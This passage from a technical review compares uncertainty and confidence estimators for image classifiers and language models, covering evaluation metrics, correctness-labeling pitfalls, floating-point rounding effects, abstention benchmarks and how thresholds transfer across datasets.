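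Rankings of methods also vary across datasets, even when the measure matches the purpose. For nine of the 13 tasks, the rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation of 0.5 or less. As corruption lowered accuracy, the AUROC for detecting errors fell on CIFAR-10 but stayed nearly constant on ImageNet, even when accuracy there dropped below 25%.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem may seem to explain these reversals in general. David Wolpert proved the first versions in the 1990s. In the version for classification, every learning algorithm has the same expected error on inputs outside its training data when averaged with equal weight over all possible ways of labeling the inputs. With two classes, that error is one half.

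Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal that are either tasty or not. Three yes-or-no features, such as whether the oatmeal is hot, give eight kinds of bowl. If a learner has tried six of them, there are four ways to label the remaining two. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases and neither right in the last. Averaged over the four cases, every learner therefore has an error of one half.

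The same argument extends to confidence estimators. Under the uniform average, every prediction on a new input has a 50% chance of being wrong, so all the $c_j$ in the proof above are equal. Every ordering then has an expected AURC of 0.5. MaxProb, MaxProb with its sign reversed, and random abstention would therefore perform equally well on average.

Most estimators in the image tests did far better than random rejection, whereas the theorem describes a world in which all of them are useless. It therefore does not explain why the order of useful estimators changes from task to task. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, giving equal weight to every labeling amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because the examples already seen would then carry no information about new ones.

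The theorem also doesn't imply that rankings will reverse on the tasks people care about. One estimator could win on every real dataset and lose only on arbitrary labelings that never occur in practice, and the estimators' uniform averages over all labelings would still be equal. The reversals seen on real datasets therefore need specific explanations, such as several valid answers, shared mistakes or unfamiliar classes.

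In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) uses a uniform distribution over problems as a tool for comparing algorithms and for proving results about non-uniform distributions. He writes that the theorems should not be read as "advocating such a distribution" for real problems. He derives them from a more general formula, in which an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it meets. He adds that a non-uniform distribution could favor either of two algorithms, so anyone who prefers one has to argue that it suits the real distribution, not only that the real distribution is non-uniform.

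Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert himself must justify the uniform average, at least when he concludes from it that all algorithms are equivalent. They defend the weaker claim that for every algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation where it does badly and another algorithm does well. The corresponding claim about confidence estimators is plausible, and the desert-animal example shows how sequence probability can fail. But even if such situations exist, we can't infer from that how common they are or which estimator will fail on a given dataset.

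Some algorithms are better than others under different assumptions about which problems are likely. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives more weight to problems with simple structure and proves that a "free lunch" then exists. However, its very general algorithms are computable only in the limit, so they are not practical.

The dispute also covers choosing a method by testing it on held-out data. Wolpert compares cross-validation, which picks the candidate with the best held-out results, with "anti-cross-validation", which picks the worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the two perform equally well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that cross-validation can still be justified relative to a given list of candidates. The standard guarantees of learning theory assume that held-out examples and future inputs come from the same distribution. Held-out data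 can therefore justify choosing one confidence estimator from a list for a particular kind of input, but the guarantee does not carry over to a different dataset.

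## How much of the disagreement comes from the measurement?

Differences in measurement explain many small changes in the ranking of confidence estimators, but the largest reversals between tasks remain after correcting for these differences. With the same task and model, the ranking can change when researchers use another metric, mark answers by another rule, score single items instead of whole lines, or compute probabilities with too few digits.

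### AUROC and methods that change the classifier

Comparing estimators by AUROC is fair when they all score the same predictions. But methods such as dropout also change the predictions, so each method is tested on different mistakes. A method can then raise its AUROC by making extra mistakes that are easy to detect.

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions, and the 5th and 8th most confident are wrong. Its AUROC is 10/16, or 0.63. A second classifier has the same confidence scores and makes the same two mistakes, but also gets the 9th and 10th predictions wrong. Its AUROC is higher, at 22/24, or 0.92, even though it makes twice as many errors. AURC, which also depends on accuracy, worsens from 0.118 to 0.149.

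The choice of metric also changed the ranking of ConfidNet, the second network that learns to predict the probability of the true class. Its developers reported a higher AUROC than dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Jaeger and colleagues reproduced this result with their convolutional networks, but dropout had the better AURC on both datasets. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000, and "dropout" means MaxProb averaged over 50 runs.

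| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConfidNet | 94.3% | 94.2% | 5.32 |
| | Dropout | 94.5% | 94.1% | 5.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | ConfidNet | 73.3% | 88.9% | 72.7 |
| | Dropout | 75.5% | 87.5% | 67.0 |

Among the twelve scores tested with these networks, ConfidNet ranked first on both datasets by AUROC, but fourth and sixth by AURC. ConfidNet and dropout are nearly tied on CIFAR-10 but differ clearly on CIFAR-100, where ConfidNet is better at finding its classifier's mistakes while dropout makes fewer mistakes. AUROC is a good measure of how well a score finds a classifier's mistakes, but a user choosing a whole system also needs to consider how many mistakes the classifier makes.

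### How AURC weights confident mistakes

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC solves this problem but has its own weakness. They accept selective risk as a measure for a system with a fixed threshold, because it gives the chance that an accepted prediction is wrong. But they object to averaging it over all thresholds, as AURC does, because this makes a few very confident mistakes count far more than the rest.

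They propose to average the generalized risk instead,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x_i)\,e_i,$$

which is the share of all inputs that the system answers wrongly. It equals selective risk times coverage. Its average over all thresholds is the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, or AUGRC. Lower is better, and the worst possible value is 0.5.

Estimators A and B from the ten-answer example show the difference. A ranks its errors at positions 4, 9 and 10, and B at 6, 7 and 10.

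| Answers given | Wrong answers with A | Wrong answers with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 or 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 or 8 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 |

Averaged over the ten thresholds, both estimators accept one wrong answer per ten questions, so both have an AUGRC of 0.10. They also tie on AUROC. B has the better AURC (0.122 against 0.141) only because selective risk divides the number of wrong answers by the number of answers given. A has one more wrong answer than B when the system gives four or five answers, and B has one more than A when it gives seven or eight, so the extra error raises A's selective risk more.

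In general, an error at position $p$ adds $(n-p+1)/n^2$ to AUGRC, so its weight falls steadily down the ranking. Traub and colleagues also derive a direct link to AUROC. If $a$ is the classifier's accuracy, then

$$\text{AUGRC}=(1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a)+\tfrac12(1-a)^2.$$

AUGRC is the chance that, of two randomly drawn predictions, the first is wrong and has the higher confidence. For A and B, the formula gives 0.085 instead of 0.10 because it treats coverage as continuous. Two estimators that score the same predictions always rank in the same order under AUGRC and AUROC.

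The formula separates the effect of ranking from that of accuracy in the ConfidNet comparison. On CIFAR-100, with values multiplied by 1,000, the first term is about 21.7 for ConfidNet and 23.1 for dropout, while the second is about 35.6 and 30.0. Relative to dropout, ConfidNet's better ranking therefore lowers its total by 1.4 points, and its lower accuracy raises it by 5.6. Traub and colleagues report totals of 57.5 for ConfidNet and 53.1 for dropout. Dropout also does better on CIFAR-10, by 4.56 to 4.70, so its advantage does not depend on how AURC weights mistakes.

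AURC can improve even when ranking and accuracy both get worse. Suppose one model's ten answers are ranked from most to least confident, and the answers at positions 1, 9 and 10 are wrong. Its AUROC is 0.67 and its AURC is 0.324. Another model gets four wrong, at positions 4, 6, 7 and 8. Its AUROC is lower, at 0.63, but its AURC appears better because it falls to 0.256, and lower is better. AUGRC, for which lower is also better, rises from 0.13 to 0.19, correctly showing that the second model is worse.

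On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found that the abstention option of DeepGamblers had higher accuracy and AUROC than the entropy of the dropout runs, but a worse AURC. Four of its 446 errors were very confident and produced sharp peaks in the selective risk. The images behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabeled. The test set has 9,000 images, so an error on the most confident one adds 1.08 to AURC but only 0.11 to AUGRC, with both metrics multiplied by 1,000. The four best AURC scores on CIFAR-10 in Jaeger and colleagues' results lie within 0.10 of each other. If the leading method's most confident image were mislabeled in every training run, that method would fall from first to eleventh of twelve.

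Traub and colleagues ranked 13 scores on the six in-domain image datasets by both metrics. The top three methods differed between the metrics on five of the six datasets. On CIFAR-10, for example, switching metrics moved the DeepGamblers abstention option from eighth place to third. Both rankings were stable when they resampled the test images 500 times, so sampling noise doesn't explain the disagreement. But on the original test images, the method in first place (or the group tied for it) was the same under both metrics on all six datasets, so AURC would have been just as good for picking a winner.

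Low coverages contribute little to the average that AUGRC computes, even though they matter most to cautious users, such as a hospital that automates only its clearest cases. Generalized risk can never exceed coverage, so a system that answers 10% of its inputs and gets every one wrong has a generalized risk of only 0.1. Traub and colleagues suggest computing AUGRC over part of the range when some coverages are irrelevant.

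### Different rules for a right answer

For images, the label is usually enough to check whether a prediction is right, but generated text needs a correctness function. ROUGE and BLEU count the words or word sequences that an answer shares with a reference answer, and the researcher sets a threshold above which the answer counts as right. Another option is a judge, a language model that compares the answer with the reference and labels it right or wrong.

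Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, distinguish random labeling errors from systematic ones. If each label flips with probability $p$, regardless of the answer, they find that

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}}=\text{AUROC}\,(1-2p)+p.$$

With $p=0.1$, an AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.66. Every method's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same rule, so the ranking stays the same but the gaps shrink.

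The formula is exact only when right and wrong answers are equally common, and the loss is larger for a good model. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong and 10% of the labels flip. Nine wrong answers keep their label, but nine right answers now count as wrong, so half of the 18 apparent errors are actually right answers. An AUROC of 0.80 then falls to about 0.65. The order of methods stays the same on average, but the gaps between them shrink by half, and in a small test set a few chance flips can reverse the order of two close methods.

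Systematic errors are more harmful than random ones because they can change the ranking of methods even in an unlimited sample. If a rule always mislabels a certain kind of answer, the effect on a method's score depends on how many such answers there are and how differently the method ranks them from the rest. Ielanskyi and colleagues found considerable disagreement between judges and word-overlap measures on common question-answering datasets, where most reference answers are only one or two words long. On CoQA and SQuAD, the ranking of uncertainty methods also depended on which of the two was used.

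They then asked how much someone promoting a method could gain by choosing the correctness function. For each method, they counted how often it ranked in the top three across the question-answering tests, first using an average over several judges and then using whichever function suited that method best.

| Estimator | In the top three, averaged judges | In the top three, most favorable function |
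|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, length-normalized | 56% | 67% |
| SentenceSAR | 44% | 56% |
| Sequence probability | 38% | 69% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| P(True) | 25% | 38% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Lowest token probability | 13% | 50% |
| TokenSAR | 6% | 6% |

Picking the best of several functions can hardly lower a method's score, so some increase was expected, but the increase is strikingly large. The lowest token probability in the answer goes from succeeding occasionally to ranking in the top three in half of the tests. With a favorable function, answer length alone does as well as the best method does under averaged judges.

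Their remedy is to use several judges, with different models and prompts, compute the AUROC separately for each, and average the results. Merging the verdicts first and computing one AUROC would not give the same number. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's score reached 0.04, giving a 95% interval of about ±0.08. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it only a little further.

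Averaging judges' scores removes only the errors that differ between judges. If every judge scores the same style of wrong answer too highly, the average will also be too high. This is a realistic risk, because Kim and colleagues found that language models often make the same mistakes even when different companies built them.

Ielanskyi and colleagues therefore also used tasks with exact checks. Unit tests can check whether a program works, and a simple script can check whether a text meets stated constraints, as in the COLLIE dataset. On COLLIE, the approximate correctness functions mostly failed to reproduce the exact check's ranking of estimators, because a text can satisfy every constraint while having nothing in common with the reference text. Only the largest judges came close, and only with a prompt adapted to the task.

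The results of Agnimo and colleagues are more reassuring. They used Llama 3.1 70B as the judge for three of their four datasets, then repeated the labeling with a Qwen model. On the short factual questions and the questions about invented things, the two judges mostly agreed. On the long Wikipedia answers, the Qwen judge found fewer hallucinations but ranked the answers by quality in much the same order, so the comparison between estimators hardly changed.

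These findings are compatible. Agnimo and colleagues replaced one capable judge with another, whereas the other study's largest disagreements were between judges and either word overlap or an exact check that the judges misinterpreted. A change of judge is therefore unlikely to explain the reversals that Agnimo and colleagues observed between datasets. Comparisons that use ROUGE deserve more suspicion, including some older results on semantic entropy and similar methods.

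### When long answers count as wrong

Answer length is a likely source of systematic error because it affects both the correctness labels and the uncertainty scores. Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is the city of Paris". The answer is right, but only one of its nine words matches. ROUGE-L, which balances the share of matching words in the answer against the share in the reference, gives it 0.2, so a threshold of 0.5 labels it incorrect. Sequence probability also tends to be low for long answers, so it seems to detect errors when it is flagging correct answers that were mislabeled.

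The next table shows six answers as two estimators might order them, from most to least confident.

| Position | Agreement among samples | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Long, right | Short, right |
| 2 | Short, right | Short, right |
| 3 | Long, right | Short, wrong |
| 4 | Short, right | Long, right |
| 5 | Short, wrong | Long, right |
| 6 | Short, wrong | Short, wrong |

With true labels, agreement has an AUROC of 1 and sequence probability has an AUROC of 0.75. If the correctness function marks both long answers wrong, agreement falls to 0.63 and sequence probability rises to 1.

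Santilli and colleagues (2025) compared ROUGE-L, judges and human annotators. According to Ielanskyi and colleagues, Santilli's group recommends judges over ROUGE-L and identifies length as an important reason why results vary. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) cites the same work for the general point that label errors can distort a ranking when the errors share a bias with the uncertainty score.

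The link between length and error is sometimes real. On RAGTruth, where people marked the errors, longer responses contained errors more often, so a user could reasonably treat length as a warning. But if counting tokens predicts errors as well as an estimator does, the estimator's performance doesn't show that it measures the model's uncertainty.

### Whole lines and single items

A long output can be scored as a whole or piece by piece. A table of numbers may contain one wrong entry, and a user would rather know which entry is doubtful than discard the table. Amit and colleagues built a benchmark, SALT, to test confidence in each piece without a judge. A program generates each problem together with its only correct output, so exact comparison shows whether each piece is right. The six main tasks are multiplying matrices, computing a Kronecker product (a larger matrix built from two smaller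 ones), predicting what a program returns, deducing truth values in logic, translating DNA letters into their complements, and collecting all the words of one category from a passage.

One study tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and scored their outputs by item, such as one matrix entry, and by line, such as one row. Confidence separated right from wrong significantly better for lines than for items. Among items within the same output, many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7, close to guessing. Pooling items from all outputs can hide this weakness, because an estimator may only be distinguishing easy problems from hard ones.

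The best confidence functions were often the same at both levels. The sum of the token log-probabilities ranked answers best, and functions based on token probabilities beat stated confidence. The choice of unit therefore affected how useful confidence was more than it affected which function was best.

Exact labels still leave some decisions about scoring. SALT matches items by position, so if a model skips one DNA letter, many later letters can be marked wrong even though each was translated correctly. High confidence in those letters may be justified. Amit and colleagues tried a more flexible alignment and found that it affected results on some tasks, but they argue that matching strictly by position is more realistic. Strict matching may have contributed to the weak results for single items.

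They also report a trade-off between accuracy and ranking. Compared with ordinary versions of the same models, written or trained-in reasoning raised accuracy by 78% and lowered AUROC by 23%, both in relative terms. They conclude that reasoning makes models less able to distinguish their errors from their correct answers. However, this comparison is like the one between ConfidNet and dropout, because a reasoning model may no longer make the mistakes that were easy to detect.

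A hypothetical example shows why the metric matters. If a model gets 40% of items right with an AUROC of 0.80, those relative changes would raise its accuracy to 71% and lower its AUROC to 0.61. Its AUGRC would fall from 0.23 to 0.12, so on average the system would let through about half as many wrong items. The lower AUROC is still a disadvantage for someone who needs to find the remaining mistakes, but it doesn't mean that a system with reasoning is worse at selective prediction overall.

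### Probabilities that round to one

Rounding was the smallest measurement error, but it had some of the largest effects. Most software stores numbers with 32 bits, which leaves no values between about 0.99999994 and 1. If a network's top raw output exceeds the others by 18 for one image and by 25 for another, the softmax gives both images a probability of exactly 1. MaxProb then rates both predictions as equally safe, although the raw outputs still distinguish them.

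Jaeger and colleagues noticed the problem when they stored their networks' outputs in 16 bits to save disk space and MaxProb got much worse. Returning to 32 bits solved it for their convolutional networks but not for the vision transformer, which is more accurate and more confident. The table gives the transformer's MaxProb results, with AURC multiplied by 1,000.

| In-domain images | Images affected, 32 bits | AURC, 32 bits | AURC, 64 bits | AUROC, 32 bits | AUROC, 64 bits |
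|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BREEDS | 52.6% | 4.56 | 1.89 | 88.9% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 3.48 | 0.95 | 85.9% | 94.9% |
| House numbers | 47.2% | 8.76 | 5.48 | 83.6% | 88.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.3% | 14.95 | 14.23 | 90.1% | 90.3% |
| Tissue | 14.5% | 1.01 | 1.01 | 96.4% | 96.4% |

Rounding can reverse a comparison between methods. On CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis distance, which does not use the softmax, had an AURC of 1.48. MaxProb is clearly better with 64 bits, at 0.95, but a researcher who kept the 32-bit default would get 3.48 and conclude that distance is the better way to find ordinary mistakes. On tissue images, the rounding made no measurable difference, so the same software setting could make MaxProb look good on one dataset and poor on another.

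Rounding also creates ties, and programs that compute AURC have treated ties differently. Jaeger and colleagues found that the code by Geifman and colleagues put tied predictions in an arbitrary order, which added noise. In the code released with ConfidNet, the risk dropped to zero below the lowest coverage the system could reach, which unfairly favored methods with many predictions tied at the highest confidence. Jaeger and colleagues corrected both faults in their own program, and recommend either 64-bit numbers or temperature scaling before the softmax.

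Recalibration can cause a similar loss. Amit and colleagues found that replacing each confidence with the observed accuracy of its bin gave the lowest calibration error but harmed the ranking, because all the predictions in a bin receive the same value and can no longer be ranked against each other.

### Which reversals survive

The largest reversals in the image tests do not depend on AURC. The table below shows three of them measured by AUGRC, with values multiplied by 1,000. The first four rows come from Traub and colleagues. The last two apply their formula to the accuracy and AUROC that Jaeger and colleagues report.

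| Method compared with MaxProb | Test images | AUGRC of the method | AUGRC of MaxProb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfidNet | Tissue, in-domain | 4.36 | 8.13 |
| | Wildlife, in-domain | 82.0 | 48.0 |
| DeepGamblers training with averaged dropout | Tissue, in-domain | 3.47 | 8.13 |
| | Tissue, another hospital | 149 | 91.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance, transformer | House numbers mixed with CIFAR-10 | 43.5 | 46.0 |
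| | Wildlife, in-domain | 109 | 64 |

Each method beats MaxProb on one set of images and loses clearly on another. Jaeger and colleagues used 64-bit numbers and no judge, so none of the errors described above explains these cases. Traub and colleagues confirm that no method consistently beats MaxProb across all the tests when AUGRC replaces AURC.

For generated text, the largest gaps are also too wide for a change of judge to explain. In Agnimo and colleagues' tests with Mistral, the AUROC of DegMat's implication version differed by 0.51 between PreciseWikiQA and RAGTruth, while using a single judge adds an uncertainty of about 0.08 either way. But the two datasets define an error differently, and changing the definition alone reordered the estimators on RAGTruth. Some of the reversal may therefore come from how errors are defined rather than from the type of question.

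Ielanskyi and colleagues used more reliable labels, averaging judges for question answering and using exact checks for code and constrained text, and still found that the best method depended on the task. Sequence probability did well on longer pieces of code, as did EigenScore, which measures how widely the internal representations of sampled answers spread. Dividing by length hurt performance in nearly every setting but helped detect scrambled input text.

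Amit and colleagues compared their ranking of confidence functions on SALT with rankings on AIME, a mathematics competition, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU multiple-choice test. At the line level, the AUROC rankings on SALT and AIME correlated at 0.68, while agreement with MMLU-Pro was weak. All three benchmarks have definite answers, so noisy judging can't be the main cause of the disagreement.

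Narrow leads are much less reliable. On PreciseWikiQA, semantic density averaged 0.75 and CCP 0.72, a gap much smaller than the uncertainty that using a single judge can add to either score. Part of that uncertainty shifts both scores in the same direction and cancels in the comparison, but we can't tell how much without scoring both methods with several judges.

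## What should a test across tasks contain?

A test across tasks should cover several causes of error, because an estimator that detects errors from one cause often misses those from another. It should also check whether a threshold chosen on one dataset works on another, which AUROC and AURC are not designed to show.

Varshney and colleagues recommended in 2022 that researchers test new methods on several tasks and in three settings: in-domain, out-of-domain and adversarial. Varying only the tasks or only the settings would not be enough. Dropout with 30 runs beat MaxProb in-domain for all six training sets, so a test with many tasks but no shifted inputs would have made dropout look like a safe choice everywhere. A test of duplicate detection alone, even in all three settings, would have missed that dropout does not improve on MaxProb for out-of-domain natural language inference. The advice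 does not specify which inputs to include, what to count as an error or how to score the results.

### Requirements for testing classifiers

Jaeger and colleagues propose three requirements, each in response to a fault they found in earlier tests.

A test across tasks should use a single score that works for any estimator and counts the estimator's effect on the classifier. Log loss needs class probabilities, so it cannot score a distance-based estimator. AUROC works for any estimator but ignores the extra mistakes a method causes the classifier to make, as in the comparison of ConfidNet with dropout. AURC and AUGRC meet both requirements.

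The test should also include varied sources of failure. Researchers had built many datasets of shifted images to test how accurate classifiers remain, but they tested confidence estimators almost entirely on in-domain images or, in out-of-distribution detection, only on new classes. Most applications that encounter unknown classes also encounter other shifts, such as images from a different scanner.

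Finally, the labels should record whether the classifier was wrong, not whether the input was unfamiliar. Suppose a hospital's classifier receives 80 scans from its usual scanner and 20 from a new one, and gets 8 of the 80 and 5 of the 20 wrong. An estimator that ranks all 20 new-scanner scans as the most uncertain, but otherwise orders scans at random, has an AUROC of 1 for detecting unfamiliar scans and only about 0.61 for detecting errors. Withholding those 20 scans lowers the selective risk only from 13% to 10%, and withholds 15 correct predictions to avoid 5 wrong ones. The label "unfamiliar" is also ambiguous. If a classifier learned "ape" from some species and is then shown another, people can disagree about whether the image is unfamiliar even when they agree about whether the prediction is correct.

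### Familiar images in a test of new classes

In their new-class tests, Jaeger and colleagues leave out familiar images the classifier gets wrong, because neither way of labeling them works well. The usual protocol for detecting unfamiliar images treats every familiar image as one to keep, so it penalizes an estimator for doubting one the classifier has misclassified. Counting these images as errors would remove the penalty, but the score would then mix ordinary mistakes with new classes.

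The classifier's accuracy still affects the result. Adding CIFAR-100 images to CIFAR-10 gives a test with 9,000 familiar and 10,000 new images. Familiar images that the network misclassifies are removed, and all new images count as errors. At 94.3% accuracy, about 8,490 familiar images remain, so 54% of the remaining images are errors. At 80% accuracy, only 7,200 would remain and the share of errors would rise to 58%, which would make AURC worse.

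Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, prefer to count ordinary errors, new classes and shifted images of known classes together, because a deployed system has to handle all of them at once. This is closer to real use, but which estimator does best then depends on how common each kind is. Suppose that, at the same coverage, one estimator catches 80% of ordinary errors and 40% of new-class images, while another catches 40% and 90%. With 100 ordinary errors and 10 new-class images, the first catches 84 in total and the second 49. With 10 ordinary errors and 100 new-class images, the first catches 48 and the second 94.

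The mixes of inputs in the separate tests are not realistic either. When Jaeger and colleagues add images of house numbers to CIFAR-10, these make up about three-quarters of the total. A developer who can estimate the real mix should use it for a combined test, and anyone else should report the separate results.

Liang and colleagues also insist on comparing scores on the same trained classifier. This comparison works for scores computed after training, but not for ensembles or new training methods, which change the classifier. For uses such as diagnosis, they add a partial AURC that averages the risk only up to a chosen coverage.

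### Additions for generated text

Of the 14 papers on uncertainty in text that Ielanskyi and colleagues list, ten test on question answering alone. They add four kinds of test:

| Addition | Datasets | When uncertainty should be high |
|---|---|---|
| Code | BigCodeBench | The program fails its unit tests |
| Constrained writing | COLLIE | The text breaks a stated constraint |
| Unanswerable questions | Known-Unknowns, SQuAD 2.0 | The question has no agreed answer, or the passage does not contain one |
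| Damaged inputs | CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 | More words of the passage are out of place |

Code and constrained writing can be checked exactly, which avoids judge errors, whereas averaging over several judges only reduces them. But an automatic checker can also make systematic mistakes. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested whether models refrain from calling a software function when none applies. One reasoning model wrote its calls in a format that the checker couldn't read, and only 20.5% of its outputs were readable. The checker counted its calls as invalid and its other responses as correct abstentions, which gave it an abstention score of 97.5% and an accuracy of 10.5%. The paper excluded the model from its comparison. A tester should therefore check the share of readable outputs before trusting any score.

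For the damaged inputs, Ielanskyi and colleagues shuffle a chosen share of the words in a passage and leave the question unchanged. For each passage, they measure how closely uncertainty rises with that share, then average the results over passages. The tester knows exactly how much damage was done, so this test needs neither a reference answer nor a judge.

However, this test does not meet the requirement that labels record the model's own errors. A model may still answer correctly when a tenth of the words are out of place, and an estimator that stays confident would then be right. Answer length was a very strong signal of damage, and dividing by length helped, unlike in most of the other tests. These results suggest that the test measures something other than the ability to find wrong answers. It is useful for checking whether an estimator responds to damage at all, but its results should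 not count towards a ranking for abstention.

Unanswerable questions fit the requirement better because any definite answer to them is a mistake. Ielanskyi and colleagues also found that every method did poorly on models without instruction training, so a test should report results for those models separately.

### Questions a model should decline

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) offers a much broader set of such questions. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 questions and cover unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. The researchers made some of the mathematics and science problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question.

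Llama 3.1 8B judges whether each response avoids a definite answer, and it was right on 88% of a human-labeled sample. The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the tested model abstains. A model that always abstained would have perfect recall, so the test also measures how often abstentions are appropriate, which was usually high.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, and none was best on every dataset. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average recall. Two models with additional training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from, even on mathematics. Letting one of them reason for longer made its answers more accurate but did not improve its abstention, which got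 worse on one set of mathematics problems.

Most of these models are now old, but newer results are similar. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models from six families with their ordinary versions. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining, which the paper attributes to their reasoning training. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), six vision-language models received an image and instructions for a robot. They abstained in 41.3% of cases when the object was missing, but in only 2.6% when the instruction could refer to several objects. More reasoning made GPT 5.4 abstain less.

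AbstentionBench scores a model's written responses, not its confidence scores, so it cannot rank uncertainty estimators without changes. A tester could use its labels to count every definite answer to an unanswerable question as an error. Responses such as "I don't know" need a separate rule, because a model can write them with high token probability. Such a response is correct on an unanswerable question and should get high confidence, but on an answerable question the tester should count it as a withheld answer, because the model has already abstained.

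This adaptation is useful because a confidence score may show doubt that is missing from the answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found more doubt in the models' written reasoning than in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but do not state this in their answers.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tests GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 2.5 on questions about images and documents, using confidence scores from MaxProb, P(True) and agreement among ten samples as baselines. Its score is the correlation between when a system abstains and when it should. No system closed even half the gap to a human expert, whose score of 0.83 was estimated rather than measured. For stated confidence, the researchers tried four thresholds and kept the one with the best combined score on the two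 test datasets, so the result doesn't show how well that threshold would work on a third.

### Thresholds that fail to transfer

A deployed system needs a threshold chosen using labeled examples. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when those examples come from a different dataset. They compared 19 methods on Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, with 1,000 test questions, 500 questions for setting the threshold and five repetitions.

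For each target $r^*$ between 0 and 1, they chose the threshold that caught that share of the wrong answers on the first dataset. They then measured the share $r$ that it caught on the test dataset. The average recall error over the set $R$ of targets is

$$\text{ARE}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r^*\in R}|r^*-r|.$$

Lower is better. A threshold that let every answer through, whatever the target, would have an error of 0.5.

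The table gives the error on TriviaQA when thresholds are set on each of three datasets: other TriviaQA questions, Natural Questions (also general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics). MARS averages token log-probabilities, giving more weight to the tokens that matter for the answer. LARS trains a small network on the question, the answer's tokens and their probabilities.

| Method | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, Natural Questions | Llama, GSM8K | GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | GPT-4o-mini, GSM8K |
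|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.077 | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 | 0.060 | 0.045 |
| Eccentricity | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.069 | 0.057 | 0.050 |
| SAR | 0.028 | 0.059 | 0.107 | 0.068 | 0.077 |
| DegMat | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.169 | 0.051 | 0.142 |
| LARS | 0.035 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.048 | 0.289 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 | 0.123 | 0.200 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 | 0.084 | 0.142 |
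| AttentionScore | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.261 | n/a | n/a |

With Llama, P(True) missed its target by an average of 3.5 percentage points when the threshold came from TriviaQA and 25.5 points when it came from GSM8K. But with GPT-4o-mini, the GSM8K thresholds for MARS and semantic entropy worked slightly better than the TriviaQA ones. According to the paper's text, only MARS, semantic entropy and Eccentricity kept their average miss below 10 points throughout, but its table shows that a variant of Eccentricity did too, with a maximum of 9.8 points.

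A ranking metric calculated on each dataset separately cannot reveal that a threshold chosen on one dataset fails on another. Suppose right answers on one dataset have uncertainty scores from 0.1 to 0.4 and wrong ones from 0.6 to 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 separates them perfectly. On another dataset, every score is half as large, so right answers score between 0.05 and 0.2 and wrong ones between 0.3 and 0.45. The AUROC is 1 on both datasets because halving the scores leaves their order unchanged, but every wrong answer on the second dataset falls below 0.5 and is accepted.

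Mixing the two datasets would reveal part of the problem, because some right answers from the first have higher uncertainty than some wrong answers from the second. Kamath and colleagues tested on a mix of familiar and unfamiliar questions.

A test should report coverage and selective risk at the transferred threshold, alongside a ranking metric, because the recall error is not enough by itself either. A random score has the same distribution on every dataset, so its threshold would transfer almost perfectly, but it would withhold right and wrong answers at the same rate.

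Image classifiers have the same problem. Jaeger and colleagues set thresholds for ConfidNet on CIFAR-100 with a method designed to keep selective risk below 15%. Selective risk stayed below that limit on in-domain test images but began to exceed it on corrupted images.

### Typos, chat history and misleading instructions

Bakman and colleagues also changed the prompts without changing the correct answers, then measured PRR on TriviaQA and GSM8K. They either added one or two typing errors or added a chat history of three earlier questions and answers before the new question. Most methods did about as well as before, but AttentionScore did worse with the chat history, perhaps because it depends on attention to earlier tokens. For GPT-4o-mini on GSM8K, a history of similar problems improved the methods based on token probabilities.

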